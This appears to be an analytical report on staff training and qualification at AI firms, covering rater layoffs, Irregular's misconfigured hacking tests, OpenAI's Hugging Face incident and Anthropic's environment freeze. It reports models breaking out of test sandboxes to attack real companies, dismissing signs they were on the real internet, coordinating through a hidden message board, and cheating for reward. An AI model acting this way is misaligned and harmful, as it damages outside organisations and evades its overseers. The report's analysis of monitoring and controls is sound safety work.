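In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested the staff who trained its chatbot Grok and dismissed at least 500 of them within about a day. It set the tests on a Thursday night, with a deadline the next morning, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The tests covered subjects such as coding, finance and medicine, and were meant to sort staff by their strengths and interests. On the evening of Friday 12 September the company emailed the dismissed staff to say it no longer needed them. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, adds that they lost access to xAI's systems at once but were paid until their contracts ended in November. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* puts the cut at about a third of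 a team of 1,500.

When Reuters asked xAI for comment for *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), the company pointed to a post about its recruitment. xAI planned to replace generalists with specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine, and promised to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

The news reports do not give a pass mark or establish whether job losses depended on the test results. A test with an overnight deadline may show who knows some medicine, but it shows little about how carefully someone rates answers over several weeks.

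AI companies have good reason to hire specialists. A doctor is much more likely than a generalist to notice a wrong dose and less likely to be swayed by confident prose, but she still has to learn the written instructions and show that she applies them consistently. Even if nobody leaves, a team that grows tenfold in a year has nine newcomers for every experienced member. The generalists xAI dismissed could have taught those newcomers how to apply its instructions.

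Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reports, citing anonymous sources, that xAI temporarily suspended recruitment of specialists in 2026, after hiring accountants, scientists and even comedians from the start of the year. Some of the sources said that the personnel department was overloaded and often could not process new candidates. xAI had also dismissed more tutors in March, and the manager of its training teams for medicine, law and science had left in April. The manager's departure may matter more than the headcount, because someone has to define a good medical rating before anyone can test for it. xAI did not respond to Perfil's questions.

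### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects at Google's contractors

Google's contract raters have complained about short deadlines and unfamiliar subjects since at least 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes Bloomberg's interviews that year with workers at the contractors Appen and Accenture. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes Bloomberg's report that they had to judge answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Bloomberg also saw documents with convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews alone, but they do not show how often raters made mistakes.

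Until December 2024, raters at GlobalLogic, another of Google's contractors, could skip a question if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. The new instructions read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites guidance seen by TechCrunch. Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the subject. One worker objected that skipping had been a way to pass the question to someone better qualified.

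Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, when combined, help the company measure how well its systems work. A rater who knows no medicine can still tell whether an answer is well organised. A note that she lacks medical knowledge would protect the results if Google then excluded her ratings from any measure of medical accuracy, but Google did not say whether it does this. If the ratings serve mainly to measure quality, a mistake shared by several raters could still lead the company to overestimate a model's accuracy. OpenAI's 2022 practice of asking raters to skip work they lacked the knowledge to judge was safer, but it is slower and requires someone else who can do the task, a weakness similar to that of Boeing's rule on who could open door plugs.

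By September 2025 the dispute had turned to working conditions. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that a former teacher working as a rater had lost his job after continuing to use workers' forums. He said this happened days after he filed a whistleblower complaint. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google's answer may be correct about employment law, but it does not settle who decides that a rater is competent. Even if a contractor runs the training, Google knows what it will use the ratings for and how much an error would matter.

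Complaints about training extend beyond Google. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), a report by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity, describes inadequate training, time pressure and unclear measures of performance. It draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. The report is useful evidence of how these workers experience the job, but it does not measure how accurate their ratings are, and workers with complaints may be more willing to answer a union's survey.

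### Recruitment through talent platforms

Specialist raters now often come through platforms such as Mercor, which recruit professionals for AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes an entry interview run by an AI avatar, which analyses candidates' technical answers, speaking pace and speech patterns. Mercor says that it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, a rate that depends as much on how many people apply as on how good the successful ones are. The interview has criterion validity only if people who do well in it go on to produce better ratings, and it seems doubtful that speaking pace predicts how well someone checks a legal argument.

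A communications specialist told Bianet that, soon after she joined a project for a leading AI laboratory, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and the workforce tripled. If nobody left, two-thirds of the people on the project were newcomers. She also said that workers were not paid for tasks that ran over the time limit. This is one worker's account, but that pay rule would give a careful rater a strong reason to stop checking when the time runs out.

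The sociologist Antonio Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that workers on gig platforms mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. An employer that leaves training to workers can still test them, but it will know less about why some fail.

Some raters now use chatbots to do their evaluations. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that contractors on ChatGPT projects were fired for using AI to complete evaluation tasks. The projects' rules banned ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and software that claims to detect AI text. A rater who copies a chatbot's judgement may feed its mistakes back into training, while the developer believes it has bought an independent human opinion. Like Uber's phone policy, the ban depends on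 what people do after they pass the entry test, so the developer has to keep checking their work.

### Measured effects and known harms

Few studies measure what would improve ratings, and the best recent evidence concerns instructions and tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared the same raters under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also received guidelines and a description of the task, including how objective or controversial it was. In the third, they could also use search engines and advanced AI models. Adding the guidelines and descriptions raised the resulting reward model's score on the researchers' tests by 1.1 points.

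The gain is modest. The researchers used a different set of examples for each condition, and had found beforehand that the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The experiment tested giving existing raters better information, not a training course or a qualification test. Still, it suggests that a developer can get better ratings from its existing raters. It also complicates the case for banning AI tools, since using one to check a fact under agreed rules is different from copying its verdict.

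Safety labels can change substantially depending on whether a developer screens its raters for consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of RLHF data and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts are not necessarily correct, because raters can be consistently wrong.

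Neither the workers' accounts nor these studies trace a particular injury, such as a patient taking a wrong dose, to an untrained rater. Such cases may have occurred, but they would be very hard to prove because a chatbot's wrong answer can also come from its initial training text, poor instructions to raters, or a later change to the model. *Users as Annotators* notes that even the effect of rating quality on a model's general performance can be hard to measure.

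A developer could learn more than outsiders can if it recorded who made each rating and which subjects that person had qualified in. It could then train one reward model on all its medical ratings and another only on those from qualified raters, and ask doctors to check the answers on which the two models disagreed. The experiment need not involve building the whole system twice, since InstructGPT's reward model was about a thirtieth of the size of the largest language model it helped to train.

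## Irregular and the misconfigured AI security tests of 2026

During security tests in 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations. The models should have had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environments left a connection open. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the environments. The case closely resembles the earlier example of the engineer who must qualify before she sets up such environments alone, but neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly that the staff who did the work were new or unqualified.

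Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and raised $80 million for it in 2025. Developers hire it to find out how much a model could help a hacker, so that they can add safeguards before release.

Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario, such as a company with a network, and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests in their public products, to measure what the model itself can do. The safety of people outside the test then depends largely on the test environment.

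### Setting up a safe test

The engineer who builds an environment first has to know whether the customer wants the model to have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need it, since real attackers use the internet. If the customer wants a sealed test, the only connection out should be to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying this before every evaluation.

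The fictional target needs a name that no real organisation uses. It also has to work, because a model that cannot reach the system it was told to attack will often look for another way to finish the exercise, and may find one outside the test environment.

The customer's instructions to the model have to match what the engineer has built. They should list the systems the model may attack and those it must leave alone. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may mistake a real website for part of the simulation. A person or an automated system also has to watch the test and be able to stop it.

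Several of these conditions failed together in one of Irregular's scenarios, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Staff invented a company name and checked whether anyone was using it. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's August 2026 account, the check missed a real but little-known domain with the same name. The model's instructions included the correct addresses inside Irregular's network, and in the vast majority of runs the model attacked the simulated company, but in a handful it targeted the real one. The internet connection was open, and the real site had weak security.

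### One fault, several incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic became the first Irregular customer to report the problem. It had begun checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a separate test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found that a model had entered real organisations' systems in six runs, across three incidents.

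In the first incident, four of the six runs hit the organisation whose domain matched the fictional company's name. The models obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, a model could not reach its fictional target, so it searched the internet for other targets and broke into a company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

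The review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

The other developers disclosed less. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional name. The next day, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular, as CTV News reported. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* adds that the model changed that company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing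 by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* dates the break-ins to May.

| Developer | First made public | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three incidents in three scenarios, later a fourth; seven runs in all |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One incident, involving a matching name |
| Meta | 5 August | One model that entered another company's systems |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies entered, one because of a matching name |

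Irregular's August account attributes all its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue, which it traces to a "single evaluation scenario". A shared issue is plausible, but a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave a clearer explanation in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. He said that the company uses one operating environment for many set-ups, and that one configuration error in it had let the models out. If so, the open connection affected several scenarios, one of which also had an unlucky name.

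The break-ins had a single cause, but that is not reassuring when Irregular tests models for four developers, because a wrong setting in a shared environment can affect all of them. The public also has to rely on customers to disclose what happened. Irregular said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before it published its account, yet Google's case did not become public until the following month. Google considered an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

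Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count works out at about 1 in 23,500, though its review also covered tests outside Irregular's environments. Both figures count only runs in which a model did something harmful. The number of runs with an open connection must have been higher, and an employer would need that number to judge the quality of the set-up work.

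At these rates, reading transcripts afterwards is a poor way to find this kind of mistake. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 1% chance of seeing a bad one, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An engineer could have found the fault in about a minute by trying to open an outside website from inside the affected environment.

### Time pressure and growth

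At a conference in London in November 2026, Lahav blamed the misconfiguration on human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended for those tests. He called the fix very straightforward and said the company had made it the same day. Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details.

The time pressure is plausible. Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Each evaluation involves at least thousands of simulations and normally at least two models, the new one and another for comparison. Each of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If a customer wants results in 48 hours and the longest run takes 34, staff have 14 hours left for everything they cannot do while it runs. It is unclear whether the turnaround includes building the environment or only running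 an existing test.

Haste may explain why someone got a setting wrong, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fault that lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, Google's from May, and nobody noticed the problem until late July. Irregular and its customers could have checked the connection before each new evaluation in that period. Irregular's staff also chose the fictional company's name when they designed the scenario, possibly long before any customer's deadline. The fault could last only because there was no effective check between the set-up and the start of a test.

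There is less evidence about Irregular's growth. Nevo, the chief technology officer, told Globes in September that the company had grown to 50 employees, that its work for the leading laboratories had expanded over the past year, and that Google and OpenAI had become clients. A month earlier, Globes had reported about 35 employees, citing the business database PitchBook. Part of the difference may be due to an out-of-date PitchBook entry. If Irregular grew from 35 to 50 people in a year and nobody left, newcomers made up 30% of its staff, well below the 55% at a firm that doubles.

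Irregular's headcount is a weak guide to its workload. Lahav said the company sometimes runs dozens or even hundreds of copies of each model at once, so a few engineers can be responsible for a very large number of tests. Irregular has not published the figures needed to judge whether hiring or workload grew faster than training: how many environments each engineer set up, how many people could check them, and how long each person had been doing the job.

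### Misunderstanding, missing barriers or lack of skill

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it, and Anthropic says neither company knew. Nevo told Globes that Anthropic's instructions had contributed to the harmful software incident and that Irregular had been unable to see them. If he is right, the people who built the environment did not know what Anthropic had told the model about it. A fully qualified engineer could have built what she thought the customer had ordered and still produced a dangerous test.

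OpenAI, Meta and Google had the same trouble, so a misunderstanding with one customer cannot fully explain it. Four developers are unlikely to have separately misunderstood Irregular in the same way. The cause was more probably an error in something they all shared, such as a default setting or the document describing it. Lahav has accepted that there was "one failure on our end".

The lack of technical barriers is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Security specialists interviewed for SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* recommended several layers, including isolation, limits on access and a way to shut a system down. Software that prevents a sealed test from starting while any outside address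 is reachable would protect everyone, regardless of who set up the test. The new catches on Boeing's door plug are the same kind of barrier.

A test at the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how monitoring can help. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, the institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is a long time for a model to operate outside its limits on the internet, but the Irregular fault went unnoticed for about six months.

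Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

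A lack of skill may have caused the misconfiguration, but this is unproven. The quick fix suggests that somebody at Irregular knew how to close the connection. That person may have set up the original tests and made a mistake under pressure, or may have had no part in the work, like Boeing's door plug expert.

### The duties of customer and contractor

A developer that sends a model to an outside tester knows things the tester does not, such as how capable the model is, which safeguards are off and what the instructions say. The tester knows how the network works and what else runs on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. This seems right, and it means that the contractor's engineers need to be qualified, but the customer also needs someone competent to specify the test and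 question the results.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It now asks every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. Before a test, the organisation should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that the exercise has a solution. During the test, a monitor set up with the test's scope should alert a person and end any run that goes beyond it. Anthropic has since resumed outside tests on these terms. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of a test with outside partners, when it allows internet access and what should make a tester stop.

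Irregular promised changes in three areas. It plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions more clearly with customers, so that both sides agree on the test. It will look for a more systematic way to revalidate evaluations before each run, including the fictional names they use, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check. It is also expanding manual review of what models do, and says the industry needs better tools for monitoring logs. Ordinary security software helps little here, because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack.

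Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said in September that Irregular had already changed its testing processes, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. No outsider has published an assessment of the changes. Irregular's own list of the changes covers procedures, tools and reviews, but includes no training or qualification requirement for the staff who set up tests.

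Contracts could also help after a fault is found. A commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment version, network rules, permitted targets and safeguards in use. If a tester finds a serious fault in a shared environment, it should have to tell every customer whose runs used that environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Irregular did warn the other laboratories within days of hearing from Anthropic, but a contract would make this a duty. The run records would let each customer find its affected tests without searching thousands of transcripts. If the records also named the engineer and the checker, they would show whether both held a current sign-off at the time.

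On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises organisations to test their controls before relying on them. Under the guidance, senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risks before an evaluation starts. They can judge this only if somebody competent has tested the environment and recorded the result.

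### An illustrative standard for environment set-up

The illustrative standard below does not come from Irregular or any other company. It applies Anthropic's advice to outside testers to qualifying one engineer. The second column lists the evidence an assessor would need before signing her off, and the third names who would check her work on every real test after that.

| Task | Evidence for sign-off | Second checker |
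|---|---|---|
| Agree the set-up with the customer | Finds a contradiction that the assessor has planted between the order, the environment and the model's instructions | A named person at the customer |
| Close all routes to the internet | Finds every open route in three practice environments, working from inside each one | A qualified colleague who did not build the environment |
| Choose fictional names | Picks out the names on a list of 20 that belong to real companies or domains, including obscure ones | A colleague who repeats the search on the day of the test |
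| Prove that the exercise works | Demonstrates a solution that uses only permitted systems | A colleague who follows the solution in the finished environment |
| Test the monitor and the stop control | Triggers a harmless breach of the rules and shows that the run ends and a person receives an alert | The person on duty during the test |

Her sign-off would expire after six months, or after three months without building an environment. It would also expire if the company changed its isolation software or shared template, or if a checker found a serious error in her work. She would then work under direct supervision until she had passed again. The clearance for each environment would last for only one evaluation, because somebody may take a free name within days.

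The second task could have caught the most important error, the open connection, if the engineer and her colleague had tested it from inside. If each of them misses an open route one time in 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 400. But if they both rely on the same configuration file, the second check adds almost nothing.

The first task could have exposed the conflict between Anthropic's instructions and Irregular's environment, but only if Anthropic had shown Irregular the instructions. The third task would probably have caught the matching name. Irregular's staff checked the name but missed the domain because it was not widely known. Looking up the exact address would find any registered domain, however obscure. The testing company could take an even simpler precaution and register the fictional company's domain itself.

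The fourth task is relevant to at least two of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to real ones. The fifth could have limited the damage in all of Anthropic's incidents. None of the five tasks would make a model less reckless, and they would offer much less protection against a model that finds an unknown flaw in a properly sealed environment, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

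The standard would also fail if staff skipped the second check whenever a customer was waiting. If the check takes two hours, it uses about 4% of a 48-hour turnaround, and someone will be tempted to save that time. The company therefore needs a rule that no test starts without the checker's signature, and the customer needs to accept in advance that results may come late.

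## OpenAI and Anthropic: growth, incidents and reassigned staff

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. OpenAI roughly tripled in size in the year to mid-2025. Both companies publish a lot about how they test their models, but much less about how they decide whether a new employee is ready to run a test alone or to respond when one goes wrong.

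### Headcounts and the share of newcomers

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then slowed hiring to protect quality.

The restraint was temporary. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, put its workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

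OpenAI's size in late 2026 is less certain. The most useful figures for its recent growth come from *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 essay by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year. He wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later.

| Company | Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Newcomers, if nobody left |
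|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 | 300 | 72% |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 300 | 940 | 68% |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 82% |
| OpenAI | February 2023 to late 2023 | 375 | 770 | 51% |
| OpenAI | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 67% |

Departures would raise all these shares. French-Owen wrote that after one year he had been at OpenAI longer than about 70% of his colleagues, which matches the growth figures if a tenth of the original staff had left.

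Anthropic's 82% covers 21 months, so it isn't comparable with the one-year figures. If the company grew at a steady rate, it had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, and the share of its staff a year later with less than a year's service was 63% if nobody had left, or 67% if one in ten had. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 1,206% more than in the same months of 2025, and that its annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Those prospectus figures imply at least 1,800 employees in the autumn of 2025, which is consistent with the estimate of 2,000.

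Both companies have therefore had a larger share of newcomers than a firm that doubles in a year, where the share is 55%. At most 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, fewer than one in five, can have worked there continuously since before 2025.

These figures cover whole companies, including sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. Neither company has published the share of newcomers among the people who build test environments or respond to security alerts, and it could be higher or lower than the company-wide share. Many recruits have years of experience at other technology firms, though not with the new company's network.

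Headcount also understates how much work experienced staff have to check. Mint reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and that the company's Claude models wrote 90% of contributions in September. At the same pace, a reviewer who needed an hour to read one engineer's daily output in 2024 would now need 45 hours. Anthropic has automated some of this checking, including a review of infrastructure changes before they take effect. Staff who still do some of the checking have to judge when the automated review is wrong, which is a different skill from writing code and needs its own test.

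### One engineer's account of OpenAI

French-Owen's essay is one person's view. He worked on products, mainly the coding agent Codex, and left a year before the Hugging Face incident, so the essay doesn't show how OpenAI trained its security staff. It is still one of the few public descriptions of how engineers worked there while the company tripled in size.

He wrote that everything breaks when a company grows that quickly, including communication, reporting lines and hiring. OpenAI's staff communicated almost entirely through the messaging service Slack. People could start on a good idea without asking permission, and teams often formed around whatever interested someone. Much of the code was in one large shared repository with no single enforced style. A library built by a Google veteran might be next to a throwaway notebook by a recent PhD graduate.

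An engineer joining such a company would have had to learn which code to trust largely by reading it and asking colleagues. Boeing's door team received the same kind of on-the-job training, and this training is weak because what newcomers learn depends on who answers their questions. The essay is about culture and has little on formal training, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also had courses or sign-offs.

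French-Owen mostly admired the result. A team of fewer than 20 people built and launched Codex in seven weeks. When it needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date, two joined the next day. He also thought the company took safety more seriously than outsiders assumed, particularly practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. Moving good engineers overnight is an advantage when they are building a product that colleagues can test before release, but it is riskier when they are isolating a model under test, because a mistake there may produce no visible fault.

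### What the companies publish about training and authorisation

The published safety documents are most specific about committees. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders assesses new models' abilities and whether safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee oversees the group's work. These arrangements determine who approves a model's release, but not who may set up the tests on which the approval depends.

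Both companies' safety policies have at some point called for emergency drills. In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, committed the company to exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model. Each company has since rewritten its policy. Drills are valuable for nonroutine tasks, but they usually test a whole organisation, whereas a nuclear plant also tests each operator and takes those who fail off the controls.

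The companies also describe limits on access. Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An account may have access to a system because its owner's job requires it, even if nobody has checked that the owner is qualified to change the system safely. A company could link access to qualification by ending the access when the owner's sign-off expires, much as Boeing's software now lets only staff with extra training start a removal record.

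Other statements are too general to reveal much about training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says that many of them need people from many departments to work together. An assessor could not use that description to decide whether one of those people was ready for the work.

Job notices show what an employer looks for in applicants but rarely describe what happens after someone starts. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman warned that whoever took the post would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". This isn't unusual for a senior manager, and the Department of Energy's order allows something similar, but it would be a poor way to introduce the manager's engineers to hazardous work.

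Neither company appears to have published a task list for the staff who build test environments, a standard for signing off those staff, or an interval for requalifying them. They may well have such documents internally. Companies keep many security procedures private, partly because an attacker could use them, and few employers in any industry publish their training manuals. But customers, regulators and the people whose systems a model might attack can't check a private standard.

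### Who saw the warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives a partial account of what OpenAI staff noticed beforehand.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board that let supposedly separate copies of a model communicate. The team also saw cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the models were using a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

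On 5 July, after a shared software service crashed, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline the same day and closed several of the gaps. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not realise at that point that the message board existed or why it mattered. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, 23 days after on-call staff let the June run continue.

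Some people at OpenAI therefore knew the important facts weeks before the attack, but the people who could have acted on those facts did not know them. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and the June responders had seen the message board. If the responders had known about the May observations, the alert would have looked like part of a pattern. OpenAI has not explained how far either group passed on its findings.

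It is unclear who had the authority to stop the run in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" it could continue, which would make the decision theirs. OpenAI itself says they "advised" that it could, which suggests that someone else could have decided otherwise. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This suggests that staff did not all know who could make these decisions, though OpenAI has not said that confusion over authority caused the delay.

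The June alert was also hard to interpret. Models are supposed to search for weaknesses during a hacking evaluation, so a responder who traces strange traffic to the evaluation has a plausible explanation for it. The responder also needs to check whether the activity stays within the limits of the test, which a security specialist trained on human intruders may never have practised. OpenAI has not published anything that identifies the responders as new or poorly trained. An experienced specialist might have been even more inclined to accept the harmless explanation, having seen many tests produce similar alerts.

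Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the models that carried it out belonged to runs that started in July. But it would probably have led someone to ask why the models were communicating at all, a question that needed an answer before 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is harsher and treats the missed warnings as evidence of significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

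No independent investigator has published a review of the staff's decisions. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to examine what the models had done. They spent six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, which were outside the agreed scope. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to the report, OpenAI's scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the decision of 27 June.

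### New rules for the people on call

OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research staff who are paged about an alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is its most important change for staff, because in June the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI's monitoring system also now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts.

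This should help inexperienced staff most, because it gives them a clear default and protects them from blame for an unnecessary pause. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic once the half-hour has passed. According to OpenAI's August report, however, the people paged decided whether to pause, and OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations when nobody responds.

Anthropic's equivalent relies less on human judgement. Its software blocks a suspected escape before the action takes effect, ends the task, then alerts a person. A tired or newly hired responder therefore can't wrongly let the task continue, although someone still has to decide whether to restart it.

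OpenAI also plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part in the response. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This assumes that the people on call would have recognised what was happening. The published plans for monitoring and incident response include no course, drill or qualification test for on-call staff. OpenAI says it is still examining the working practices that shaped its response, so it may add such measures later.

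If this kind of rota always has one person on call from each of the three teams, and nobody is on call more often than one week in six, the company needs 18 people who can make the decision. It must qualify all of them before the rota starts and replace each one who leaves.

The job also has some of the monotony that made it hard for Uber's safety operators to stay attentive. If the system sent 20 severe alerts a week and one a year was a real escape, responders would handle about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and each would make the next alert a little easier to dismiss. OpenAI could keep responders alert by mixing realistic test alerts with the system's own and recording who pauses the run. The evidence from 27 June would also make a good exam question. An assessor could show a trainee the alert and the message board, start the 30-minute clock, and fail anyone who lets the run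 continue without establishing that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's reviewers and the month-long freeze

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also short of human judgement for reviewing its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it partly trains its models. These tasks reward the model for succeeding, so if it can earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each one is sound.

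By that spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could remove or repair them. In April it froze all changes to the environments used for training its production models for about a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the system, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and each repaired one had to be recertified before returning to training.

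The freeze directly addressed growth that had outpaced supervision. Hiring more reviewers would have taken up experienced staff's time in training them, whereas stopping new work let the existing reviewers start catching up immediately. A company can do this only if its managers accept a month's delay. The FAA had to impose a comparable limit on Boeing.

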